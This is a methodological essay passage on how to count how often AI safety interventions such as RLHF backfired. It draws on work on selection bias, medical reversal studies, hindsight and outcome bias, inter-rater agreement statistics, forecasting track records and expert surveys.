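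Raters could also replace "did harm" with a narrower outcome, such as "sped up commercial deployment". Christiano, Habryka, Ngo and Marks all accept that RLHF did this, although they disagree about how much. But as Marks points out, nearly all progress in alignment makes AI easier to sell. If every successful safety method counts as having sped up deployment, the rate will be close to 100% and will mostly measure whether methods worked. A threshold, such as bringing deployment forward by at least a month, would make the outcome more informative. But a critic who then calls the result a backfire rate is again assuming, without argument, that speed is harmful.

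Some cases will still have no defensible verdict, and raters should mark them "cannot be judged" instead of guessing. If six of the 60 invented interventions backfired and nobody can judge another 20, the true rate is between 10% and 43%. If nobody can judge 50 of the 60, it is between 10% and 93%, and the sceptic is right for practical purposes. Whether a useful rate exists therefore depends on how many cases are like RLHF, and nobody can know that before trying to judge them.

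The "cannot be judged" category is also open to abuse. A lab can measure how much an intervention improves its model's behaviour, but nobody can measure whether the intervention made a race start earlier. As Marks acknowledged to Ngo, it is easier to observe the impact of doing something than of not doing it, which biases retrospective assessments in favour of action. Harmful cases may therefore be classed as "cannot be judged" more often than helpful ones. To limit this, raters who use the category should have to name the premise that would settle the case.

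The entry for InstructGPT might then record that it made models more useful and more truthful, and probably sped up commercial deployment by somewhere between days and months. It was positive by the paper's own narrow standard. By the broader standard of reducing harm from AI, it was positive if faster progress is harmless and RLHF hid no deeper problems, and negative if each week of speed-up does great harm. A rater who takes no position on those premises would enter "cannot be judged".

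## Gathering cases without cherry-picking

RLHF is a useful test case because many people have argued that it did harm, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how often AI safety work backfires.

### Selection on the outcome

Social scientists use the term "selection on the outcome" for picking cases because of how they turned out. A list of only cases that backfired has a backfire rate of 100%, whatever happened elsewhere in the field. Adding six successes to six cases that backfired makes the rate 50%, but that figure only reflects the decision to add six.

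Selecting cases by their outcome can also mislead people about causes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined a theory that repressing workers helps developing countries grow. Its supporters had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and tightly controlled their workers. But slow-growing countries might have repressed workers just as much. Geddes scored each country's repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a larger sample that included slow-growing countries from other regions, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes cautioned that such a simple test could not refute the theory, but it removed the apparent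 evidence for it.

The same thing could happen with backfires. Suppose 50 of the 60 interventions in the invented class came from AI companies, including five of the six that backfired. The backfire rate would be 10% both at companies (5 of 50) and elsewhere (1 of 10), but someone who looked only at the six backfires might see a reason not to fund safety work at companies.

Researchers can select cases by outcome without meaning to. Some of the scholars Geddes criticised had studied the region they knew. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing East Asia meant choosing fast growth. Counting only the AI safety projects that people still argue about creates a similar problem, because projects that seem to have gone wrong attract more argument.

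Detailed studies of failures are still useful. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, David Collier and James Mahoney agree that qualitative researchers should worry about selection bias, but find that misunderstandings sometimes hinder discussions of it. In his history of RLHF, for example, Richard Ngo doesn't claim to measure a rate, so he can reasonably choose a case he thinks went badly. His account can suggest how a safety programme might speed up AI, and other researchers can look for the same pattern in cases they chose differently.

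### Cases that people forget

Even someone who tries to remember every AI safety intervention will think of famous organisations first. The only organisations in Schmied's main list of possible harms are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Little-known groups could do harm too, and Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky's worry that a safety researcher might do net harm just by annoying the wrong person. Nobody is likely to write up a case like that, so it would be easy to miss.

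Quiet successes are also hard to find. When Nuño Sempere reviewed grants in 2021 for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he was surprised by how little he could learn online about many of the recipients. At first he was inclined to think their projects had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to locate.

The least visible interventions are decisions not to do something. In a 2026 comment on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described one. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. The ideas seemed likely to speed up AI, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken".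 He thinks pursuing the ideas might have made the group larger and its members richer and more famous. Instead, the group struggled for a while to keep staff and raise money.

Sam Marks's point about the low visibility of inaction therefore applies to which cases people think to judge, as well as to their verdicts. Suppose 20 groups quietly held back a dangerous idea, and all 20 decisions did good. Adding them to the invented class of 60 would lower the backfire rate from 10% to 7.5%. Most such decisions have no public safety case, so they wouldn't get a row under the unit rule anyway. The resulting rate covers announced interventions, and whoever publishes it should say so.

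### What expert nominations can supply

One way to find more cases is to ask people who know the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer from FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The last question was whether the AI safety community had made or was making any big mistakes. This is open nomination, since the experts could name whatever they liked.

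Nine of them thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause.

Five of the 17 experts (29%) brought up the view that the three companies did harm. The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the other 71% don't necessarily disagree. The interviewer also chose people partly for their seniority and availability. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, was available, although several interviewees criticised it. Even a perfect sample would show the share of experts who hold a view, not the share of interventions that backfired.

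Many of the answers can't be recorded as cases in a dataset. Insularity is a habit with no date, and neglecting policy is an omission. The founding of OpenAI and particular campaigns for a pause are better candidates. So is MIRI's secrecy about its research, which Ajeya Cotra named as a mistake. Ngo cites the same secrecy as an example of integrity, because MIRI was trying not to speed up AI. Both may be right, since MIRI could have acted with integrity and still done harm.

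"Mistake" also covers much more than backfiring. Ryan Greenblatt told the interviewer that most things people in the field do are probably mistakes, but he meant that they seem perhaps three times worse than what those people would do if they understood the situation better. A project that does a third of the good it could have done hasn't backfired, because it still does some good.

Comparing two independent lists of nominations can give a rough idea of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose one group of experts names 12 suspected backfires, another names 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's cases. If it also found half of all suspected backfires, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, but the method assumes that every case is equally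 easy to find. Both groups would probably name a well-known case like OpenAI, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimated total is also only the numerator of a backfire rate, and the denominator would still be missing.

Expert nominations are most useful for checking a list drawn from another source. If experts name 16 suspected backfires and a proposed sampling frame contains only two of them, the frame probably leaves out an important kind of work. The researcher should then look for a broader frame rather than add the other 14 cases by hand, which would again select cases by their outcome.

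### A closed list of grants

Sempere's review started from a closed list, one whose membership somebody else had settled for another purpose. He took the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which gave recipients at least two years to produce something. He set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest. He graded the other 23 as follows:

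| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Excluding the six with very little information raises the share to 11 of 17 (65%). Measured by money granted, excluding them raises the share from 41% to 63%. Sempere described the success rate as 30% to 40%, which is lower than his table implies. If the six unclear grants and the five he set aside had all failed, the share would be 11 of 28 (39%). If those other 11 had all succeeded, it would be 22 of 28 (79%). Readers can calculate this range only because Sempere reported what he left out.

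We can't calculate a backfire rate from these figures because Sempere had no grade for harm. A grant that made things worse could be anywhere in the table, including the top row. For example, he gave the highest grade to a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The nine videos Miles made after the grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before it. But Sempere noted that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change, and that this was still uncertain. The view count would have been just as high if the videos had turned viewers against AI safety.

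Outsiders cannot easily add the missing grade, because Sempere kept most of his notes on individual grants private. He did so partly because a public verdict might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and partly because his judgements were speculative and a wrong one could do damage. This was considerate, and the problem would be more serious for a count of backfires, since publishing that someone "did harm" is worse than publishing that they were "not successful". Researchers could publish verdicts on large organisations by name and those on individuals only as totals, but then critics could check only part of the work.

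The list also needs filtering. One grant paid for a Moscow community centre for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, which is at most an indirect AI safety intervention.

### How medicine counts reversals

Medicine has the best-developed method for counting favoured practices that turned out badly. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. They classified the 1,344 articles about a medical practice by whether the practice was new or established and whether the result was good or bad. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) were reversals, meaning they found the practice no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 (38%) were reaffirmations, meaning they found it better, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

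This design avoids selection on the outcome because Prasad and colleagues collected the reaffirmations and reversals in the same search. The journal's editors had also chosen the articles years earlier, so the researchers did not pick them. The failure rate for established practices still depends on how one treats inconclusive articles. Leaving out all 79 raises it from 40% to 51%.

The later review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, which found 396 reversals, or about 24% of trials of established practices, added a check. For each apparent reversal, they looked for a systematic review, which combines the evidence from many studies. The 396 exclude 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews refuted. Of the 396, systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive for 109, and they found no systematic review for the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals would cut the rate from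 24% to 13%. They also published summaries of all 396, so that anyone who disagrees can reclassify them.

Researchers may be more likely to test a practice they already doubt, which would make the reversal rate among tested practices higher than the rate among all practices. Unpublished negative trials have the opposite effect. Haslam and colleagues, who applied the method to cancer journals, cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published. Their list omits olaratumab, a cancer drug that failed a large trial, because the result had appeared only in an abstract and outside scientific journals.

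Haslam and colleagues also measured how long the failed practices had been in use before the trial that reversed them. The median was nine years, with a range of 1 to 50. If faults in AI safety interventions took as long to find, a count made today would miss many backfires among interventions from the 2020s.

The analogy with medicine fails at the most important step, which is finding out what would have happened without the intervention. Medical researchers can do this by giving a treatment to only some of the patients in a trial, but nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without RLHF.

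Trials also give medicine a ready-made class of evaluated practices. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be interventions with a published retrospective, such as Paul Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. Few such retrospectives exist, and people mostly write them about disputed projects they took part in. AI safety researchers can screen a fixed list, as medicine does, but they have to find the list and the verdicts elsewhere.

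### Nobody has published the full count

There still seems to be no study that grades each intervention on a fixed list of AI safety interventions for harm. A commenter on Ngo's 2026 essay wanted someone to try to quantify the harm from faster AI races "instead of just vibes", which suggests that others hadn't seen such a study either. The FAR AI interviews cover possible harms but provide no denominator for calculating how often they occur. Sempere's review has one, but doesn't cover harms.

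*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A researcher could use these papers as a sampling frame, since nobody compiled them to show that safety research does harm or good. But the start date excludes the RLHF papers of 2017 and 2019, and the set omits interventions that aren't papers, such as grants, laws and campaigns. The corporate papers also concentrate on alignment and testing, so a sample of them would mostly measure how often those two kinds of work backfire.

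*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a preregistered protocol, recorded before coding began, that calls for a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas: RLHF, safety testing, robustness, and mechanistic interpretability. Coders check each paper for five yes-or-no features. In the results so far, none of the RLHF or interpretability papers included a worst-case evaluation. These features concern how researchers test and report their work, and a badly reported paper may do no harm, but a count of backfires could still use most of the procedure.

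A random sample would need to be larger if backfires are rare. If 1% of the papers in a sampling frame described an intervention that backfired, a random sample of 30 would have a 74% chance of containing none of them. If 10% did, that chance would be only 4%.

### A protocol for counting past cases

The researcher should first fix the frame. For a broad count, the frame will have to combine several lists, such as a set of papers, all the grants a funder made in certain years, and all the AI laws that certain governments adopted. The start and end dates need a reason unrelated to any particular case. Geddes mentions that choosing the end point of a historical study by its outcome is another form of selection, and a count that stopped a month after a scandal would have that problem.

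If the combined list is too long to judge in full, the researcher can draw a random sample from each part and weight the results by the size of each part. Suppose the list has 400 papers on safety testing and 100 on RLHF, and the researcher samples 25 of each. One of the sampled testing papers (4%) and five of the sampled RLHF papers (20%) describe an intervention that backfired. The unweighted rate is 6 in 50, or 12%. But testing papers make up 80% of the list, so the weighted rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 7%.

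Next, the researcher should register the rules with a public archive that records the date. The codebook has to specify the unit of counting, the minimum grade on the claim-strength scale, whose claims count, the 90-day window, the test of harm and the family labels. Everyone involved will already know about famous outcomes such as ChatGPT's, but registration stops them from changing "clearly positive" to "robustly positive" after seeing which choice gives the more striking rate. They can change a rule that proves unworkable if they publish both versions and the rate under each.

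One group of coders should first grade what supporters said, reading only documents from around the time of the decision. A second group should then judge the harm without changing those grades. Removing names from the documents will help with obscure projects, though any coder in the field would recognise a paper on InstructGPT. The expert surveys of 2022 and 2023 can serve only as background.

The sample should keep the cases that nobody disputes. Most will be papers or grants with no critical essays about them, and a rater will be tempted to mark them "positive" without looking for harm. Spending equal time searching for harm in every case is fairer, because a researcher who spends a month on RLHF and ten minutes on each of the others will find most of the harm in RLHF.

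Many of these undisputed cases will have had no detectable effect, and they can distort the rate too. If 40 of the 60 hypothetical interventions changed nothing, six backfires are 10% of the class but 30% of the interventions that made a difference. A defender of the field could lower the backfire rate by adding forgotten papers. The medical reviews treat established practices separately to deal with this, and AI safety researchers could report a second rate for interventions that at least one company, government or other outside group adopted. They would have to define adoption in advance, because people may be more likely to remember that a project was adopted if it did harm.

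Finally, the researcher should publish every exclusion with its reason. Suppose the frame has 500 entries. The researcher excludes 180 because they have no public safety case of their own, and another 260 because their supporters made claims weaker than "clearly positive". That leaves 60 in the class, including 20 that raters could not judge. A reader who thinks the coders were too strict about claims can then look through the 260 and calculate a different rate.

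### A register of future cases

A retrospective count relies on old documents and on people who already know what happened. The alternative is a forward register, a list to which someone adds each intervention when it begins. Each entry would record what supporters claim, what they would accept as evidence of harm, and the fixed dates when raters will check.

| | Backward count | Forward register |
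|---|---|---|
| First results | Within months | After several years |
| Supporters' claims | Coders reconstruct them | Supporters state them at the start |
| Forgotten cases | Likely to be missing | Stay on the list |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Can influence which cases people include | Can't influence which cases people include |
| Supporters' behaviour | They didn't know anyone would count | They may word their claims to look good later |
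| The world without the intervention | Unknown | Still unknown, though supporters can name a comparison in advance |

A register needs a frame as much as a backward count does, or its founders will just enter the projects they find interesting. One possible source is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a July 2026 report that came out of a conference that May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, governments and universities. It draws on the International AI Safety Report and other recent attempts to set research priorities, and was revised through several rounds of comments. It was meant to identify points of broad agreement, so it doesn't just list one funder's preferences.

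The report divides technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse. These areas have 13 numbered subsections in total, which are much too broad to be interventions but could organise a search. For instance, the register could take the first ten projects in each subsection that publish a safety case after 1 January 2027, giving 130 entries. Ten is arbitrary, but nobody could choose it to favour a conclusion, because the projects wouldn't exist yet.

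A topic's place on the list of priorities doesn't show that it carries little risk. Casper and Mindermann describe some research as an area of "mutual interest" in which developers have minimal downside risks in collaborating. The passage is about rivals sharing research, and the risk in question is mainly the loss of a competitive advantage. It doesn't rule out harm to the world, so coding it as a small-downside claim would be a mistake. A project would enter the main count only if its own supporters made that claim.

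The report also includes priorities where a backfire is easy to imagine, such as developing AI tools that help defenders find and fix security flaws. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of flaws people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Attackers could use such a tool too, and defenders need time to repair the flaws they find. The register entry could state in advance that the tool will count as harmful if attackers exploit more flaws in the software it covers than in similar software it doesn't cover. That comparison would be much weaker than a randomised trial, because defenders may use the tool first on the software that attackers target most. But agreeing on it in 2027 would prevent an argument in 2030 about which comparison to use.

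The Singapore report doesn't cover policy research, so laws and campaigns would need a separate list. Decisions to withhold something would also be missing. In the discussion of Kulveit's comment, someone suggested that people who withhold a dangerous idea could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text. Once others have published the same idea, the original group can release its text, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Another commenter objected that proving the idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which few people will do for something they don't intend to use. A register could instead accept a short note, hashed the same way. The note would prove only that the group had the idea and chose not to publish it, so raters would still have to judge whether withholding it delayed anything.

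## Scoring verdicts with independent raters and surveys

The coders who grade supporters' claims should not also be the raters who judge whether an intervention did net harm, mainly because knowing how a decision turned out changes how people see it.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read something false.

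Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and groups. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave their highest relevance rating to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

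In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but they overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known. Telling coders to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. But hiding outcomes from coders takes little effort, and the bias could seriously distort a count. A coder who knows about the race that followed ChatGPT may read a vague caveat in an earlier paper as a clear warning, and lower the grade. Suppose coders do this to two of the six backfires in the invented class of 60, and both drop below "clearly positive". Those two then leave the class, and the backfire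 rate falls from 10% to 4 in 58, or about 7%.

Knowing how a decision turned out biases judgements of its quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Across five studies, they still rated the thinking as better, the decision-maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them when the result was good.

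The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated it with 692 and found the same bias in medical scenarios. The gap between ratings after good and bad results was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision.

Raters judging whether an intervention helped or harmed are supposed to use its outcome, so outcome bias is not a problem for that verdict. It becomes a problem if the same raters also grade the claim, or judge whether the people behind it had the integrity that Richard Ngo's condition for "robustly valuable" research requires. Raters can also make the opposite error, concluding too quickly that a team did harm because they think it was reckless. A separate question about whether the decision was a reasonable bet lets them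 record that opinion elsewhere.

### What to hide from whom

Blinding means keeping information from people when it could distort their judgement. Coders and raters need different things hidden.

| Information | Claim coders | Sign raters |
|---|---|---|
| What supporters wrote at the time | Shown | Only the standard and time horizon they gave |
| What happened afterwards | Hidden | Shown |
| Names of people and organisations | Hidden where possible | Shown, because raters need them to trace effects |
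| The grade of the claim | Coders assign it | Hidden |
| Other people's answers | Hidden | Hidden until everyone has voted |

Hiding the grade matters because a rater who knows that supporters called a project "robustly positive" may look harder for its failures or give it the benefit of the doubt.

Blinding often fails for well-known cases, but researchers can check how often. In *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, a discussion of how volunteers should score predictions by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, someone suggested a checkbox asking whether the volunteer thought a prediction was Kurzweil's. The reply was that volunteers would probably discover the source while researching their answers. Claim coders have less reason to search the web, so hiding the source should work better for them. After each grade, they can report whether they recognised the project and what they think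 became of it.

Researchers can also borrow Fischhoff's design to measure the bias directly. They could take 20 obscure funding proposals and tell a random half of the coders how each project ended. If those coders grade the failed projects lower than the other coders do, knowing the outcome is affecting the grades, and the researchers can estimate by how much.

None of this protects sign raters from hindsight bias, which can affect their view of what would have happened without the intervention. Now that ChatGPT exists, it may seem obvious that some company would have released a similar product around the same time. A rater who thinks so will conclude that earlier work on RLHF made little difference, good or bad. Asking raters to describe at least one other way things could have gone before they vote may make them less certain.

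### Measuring agreement

If two raters judge the same cases independently, researchers can check how often they agree. Suppose they judge 40 interventions as follows:

| | Rater B: backfired | Rater B: did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: backfired** | 6 | 4 |
| **Rater A: did not** | 4 | 26 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 cases, or 80%. But they would agree on many cases even if they answered at random, because both usually say "did not". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

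κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater says "backfired" in 10 of 40 cases, or 25%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "backfired" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases and "did not" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 62.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. The raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement.

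The two raters agree on only six backfires (15% of the cases), though at least one of them sees a backfire in 14 (35%). Comparing only their totals would hide this disagreement, because both report a backfire rate of 25%.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when backfires are rare. Suppose two other raters each find two backfires among 40 cases, with no overlap. They agree on 36 cases, or 90%. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Both raters think backfires are uncommon, but they disagree about which cases backfired.

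Kappa in this form compares two raters who judged the same cases. A larger project might have 12 raters who each judge 20 of 60 cases, so that every case gets four verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this, as well as cases where somebody skipped a question. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same case, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from pairing verdicts at random across the whole pool. In the first example, the raters disagree on 20% of cases. The pool holds 80 verdicts, of which 20 are "backfired", so two verdicts drawn at random differ about 38% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.38, again about 0.47. If one of a case's four raters gives no answer, the other three still count, but a case with only one verdict drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on data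 with an alpha of at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, the raters in the first example need a clearer codebook before anyone uses their verdicts.

Researchers should count "cannot be judged" as an answer. Suppose one rater says that a project backfired and three say that nobody can know, which is a serious disagreement. If the three answers are treated as missing, only one rating is left, so the case drops out and alpha may come out too high. An answer should count as missing only if the rater skipped the case or had a conflict of interest.

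High agreement among raters doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. If they have all read the same critical essay about RLHF, they may all repeat its mistakes. They can also agree perfectly about something other than what the researcher wanted to measure. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* describes a likely example in a dataset of AI predictions. A comparison of experts with non-experts had apparently used a column that recorded whether each prediction relied on unexplained expert opinion. Kurzweil and four other people each appeared in the dataset at least twice, with at least one prediction marked as relying on such opinion and at least one marked as not. Two coders could have agreed on every entry in that column, and it still wouldn't have shown who was an expert.

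As a partial check, raters could also judge cases with a known answer, such as medical practices that randomised trials later tested. One is the wearable tracker that led to less weight loss. If raters call it a backfire only when they think its designers were careless, they haven't understood the definition. But passing this test wouldn't show that they can judge what would have happened without RLHF.

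### How others have scored old claims

Volunteers and contractors have scored old predictions about technology. They disagreed a lot, even though this is easier than judging whether an intervention backfired, which requires estimating what would have happened without it.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong reported a test of the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers to judge them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, giving 531 assessments. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early wouldn't all have judged the same ones. They rated each statement "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false".

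Armstrong tried to limit hindsight bias by telling volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood. His example was the prediction "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it seems to have only one meaning, but before then it could have referred to the decline of two institutions or to a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. Coders grading a phrase like "broadly beneficial" in an old announcement need the same instructions.

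The volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The two groups rated almost exactly the same statements, so the difference probably comes mostly from the raters and how they worked. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to judge, and gave a second opinion on only 33 of them.

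Kurzweil scored himself at 102 correct out of 108, or 94%. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) called his self-assessment very inaccurate. Some of the gap may arise because Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and Armstrong counted 172 statements. One of Armstrong's volunteers complained about a sentence predicting that roads for long-distance travel would be intelligent but local roads would be conventional. Splitting it produced one false statement and one true but trivial one.

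Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The 34 raters gave 3,078 assessments of 105 statements, and about half of the assessments were "false". On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of the raters' answers to a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if they all agreed, about 1.4 if they spread evenly over the five answers, and 2 if half chose each extreme. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. One of the most divisive statements was that computation would be everywhere, so it would rarely matter if a student didn't have a computer. Raters who knew all the facts about schools could still disagree about what "everywhere" and "rarely" mean.

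Holden Karnofsky commissioned a larger project from the consultancy Arb Research on predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and contractors scored hundreds of predictions for accuracy and difficulty, as Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The table shows his results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, plus a column that counts ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong.

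| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, ambiguous left out | Correct, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky disagreed with some of the scores. Arb published all of them and offered readers $5 for every cell they persuaded it to change. One reader disputed the score for Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would arrive much sooner than in fifty years, pointing out that Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb had marked the prediction wrong because it took Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people, and it kept that score. The same reader objected to a "correct" mark for Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb changed that mark to "ambiguous", though the reader still thought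 the prediction was wrong.

A researcher counting backfires should copy the public spreadsheet and the bounty. But a bounty that pays only for changes could attract complaints mainly from people who dislike the result, so the researcher should also ask a few outsiders to check a random sample of the verdicts.

### Who the raters are

An expert panel can have views that are unusual for the field. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on AI and other threats to humanity's survival. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers put the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 at 34% on average.

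Survey respondents also said whether people working on these threats should direct more or fewer resources, "on the current margin", towards various problems. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2).

That doesn't mean respondents thought work on misaligned AI was harmful, since someone can consider a programme excellent and still think it has enough money. Jan Kulveit also suspected that respondents had understood the question differently, with some asking for more of everything and others assuming that any increase required a cut elsewhere. The answers therefore can't be used to judge whether the work helped or harmed.

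Kulveit's main objection was that the organisers had heavily selected attendees for views common at Constellation and Trajan House, two offices used by people in AI safety and effective altruism. In his account, they invited people partly for sharing those views, had them read memos by central figures in the same group, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. He guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

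An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but that Kulveit overstated the memos' influence, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser had the impression that leaders held a wide range of views.

Ngo thought this missed Kulveit's point, because several groups concerned about existential risk don't fit that description. He listed people around MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, academic machine learning, research on the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented. Ngo suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus.

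Supporters of an AI pause will probably judge RLHF more harshly than Anthropic staff will, so a panel that leaves out either group will bias the count of backfires in a predictable direction.

Outside raters would avoid some of these loyalties, but they know less. *Can you crowdsource expertise?* compared online workers with experts on tests of judgement in medicine, communication and the military. Pooled answers from the two groups produced very similar scoring keys, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.94. Individual ratings matched less well, and in the medical test they led to the same classification only 61% of the time. Pooling many outsiders' ratings might therefore work for interpreting claims, which mostly takes careful reading. It is less promising for deciding whether a training method sped up a race, because the outsiders may all lack the same technical knowledge.

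A panel stratified by worldview is the best option for sign verdicts. The researcher might recruit four raters from each of Ngo's five groups, four from the group that Kulveit described and four informed outsiders, such as historians of technology, for a total of 28. Before seeing any cases, raters should answer a few fixed questions about AI, including whether faster progress is harmful, because their answers indicate their worldview better than their employer does.

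Nobody should rate a project that they worked on, funded or directly competed with, and Kurzweil's 94% illustrates why. The rule should also exclude people who have publicly argued that the project backfired, since they have a reputation to protect too. This will exclude many of the people who know most about a case, because the same people move between a few companies and funders in this field. They can still write a short factual brief. For RLHF, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka could each write a page, correct errors in the other's, and leave the verdict to others.

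### The question to ask

Several natural questions would get answers about something other than backfiring.

| Question | Someone could answer yes even though... |
|---|---|
| "Was it a mistake?" | it did some good, but less than other work would have done |
| "Should it get fewer resources?" | it does good and already has plenty of money |
| "Did it cause harm?" | it prevented more harm than it caused |
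| "Did it speed up AI progress?" | its benefits outweighed any harm from the extra speed |

A usable question has to state the comparison, the period and the standard:

> Between [date of the intervention] and [end date], did [intervention] make things better or worse by this standard: [the standard its supporters gave]? Compare what happened with what you think would have happened if the people responsible had done nothing instead. Include the intervention's effects on what other people did.

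The answer options would be:

- Better
- Worse
- Mixed: it had large benefits and large harms that roughly cancel out
- Little or no difference
- Cannot be judged, because the answer depends on: ______
- No answer: I don't know the case well enough, or I have a conflict of interest

Only a verdict of "worse" counts as a backfire. For InstructGPT, the dates might be March 2022 and December 2026, and the standard would be reducing harm from AI.

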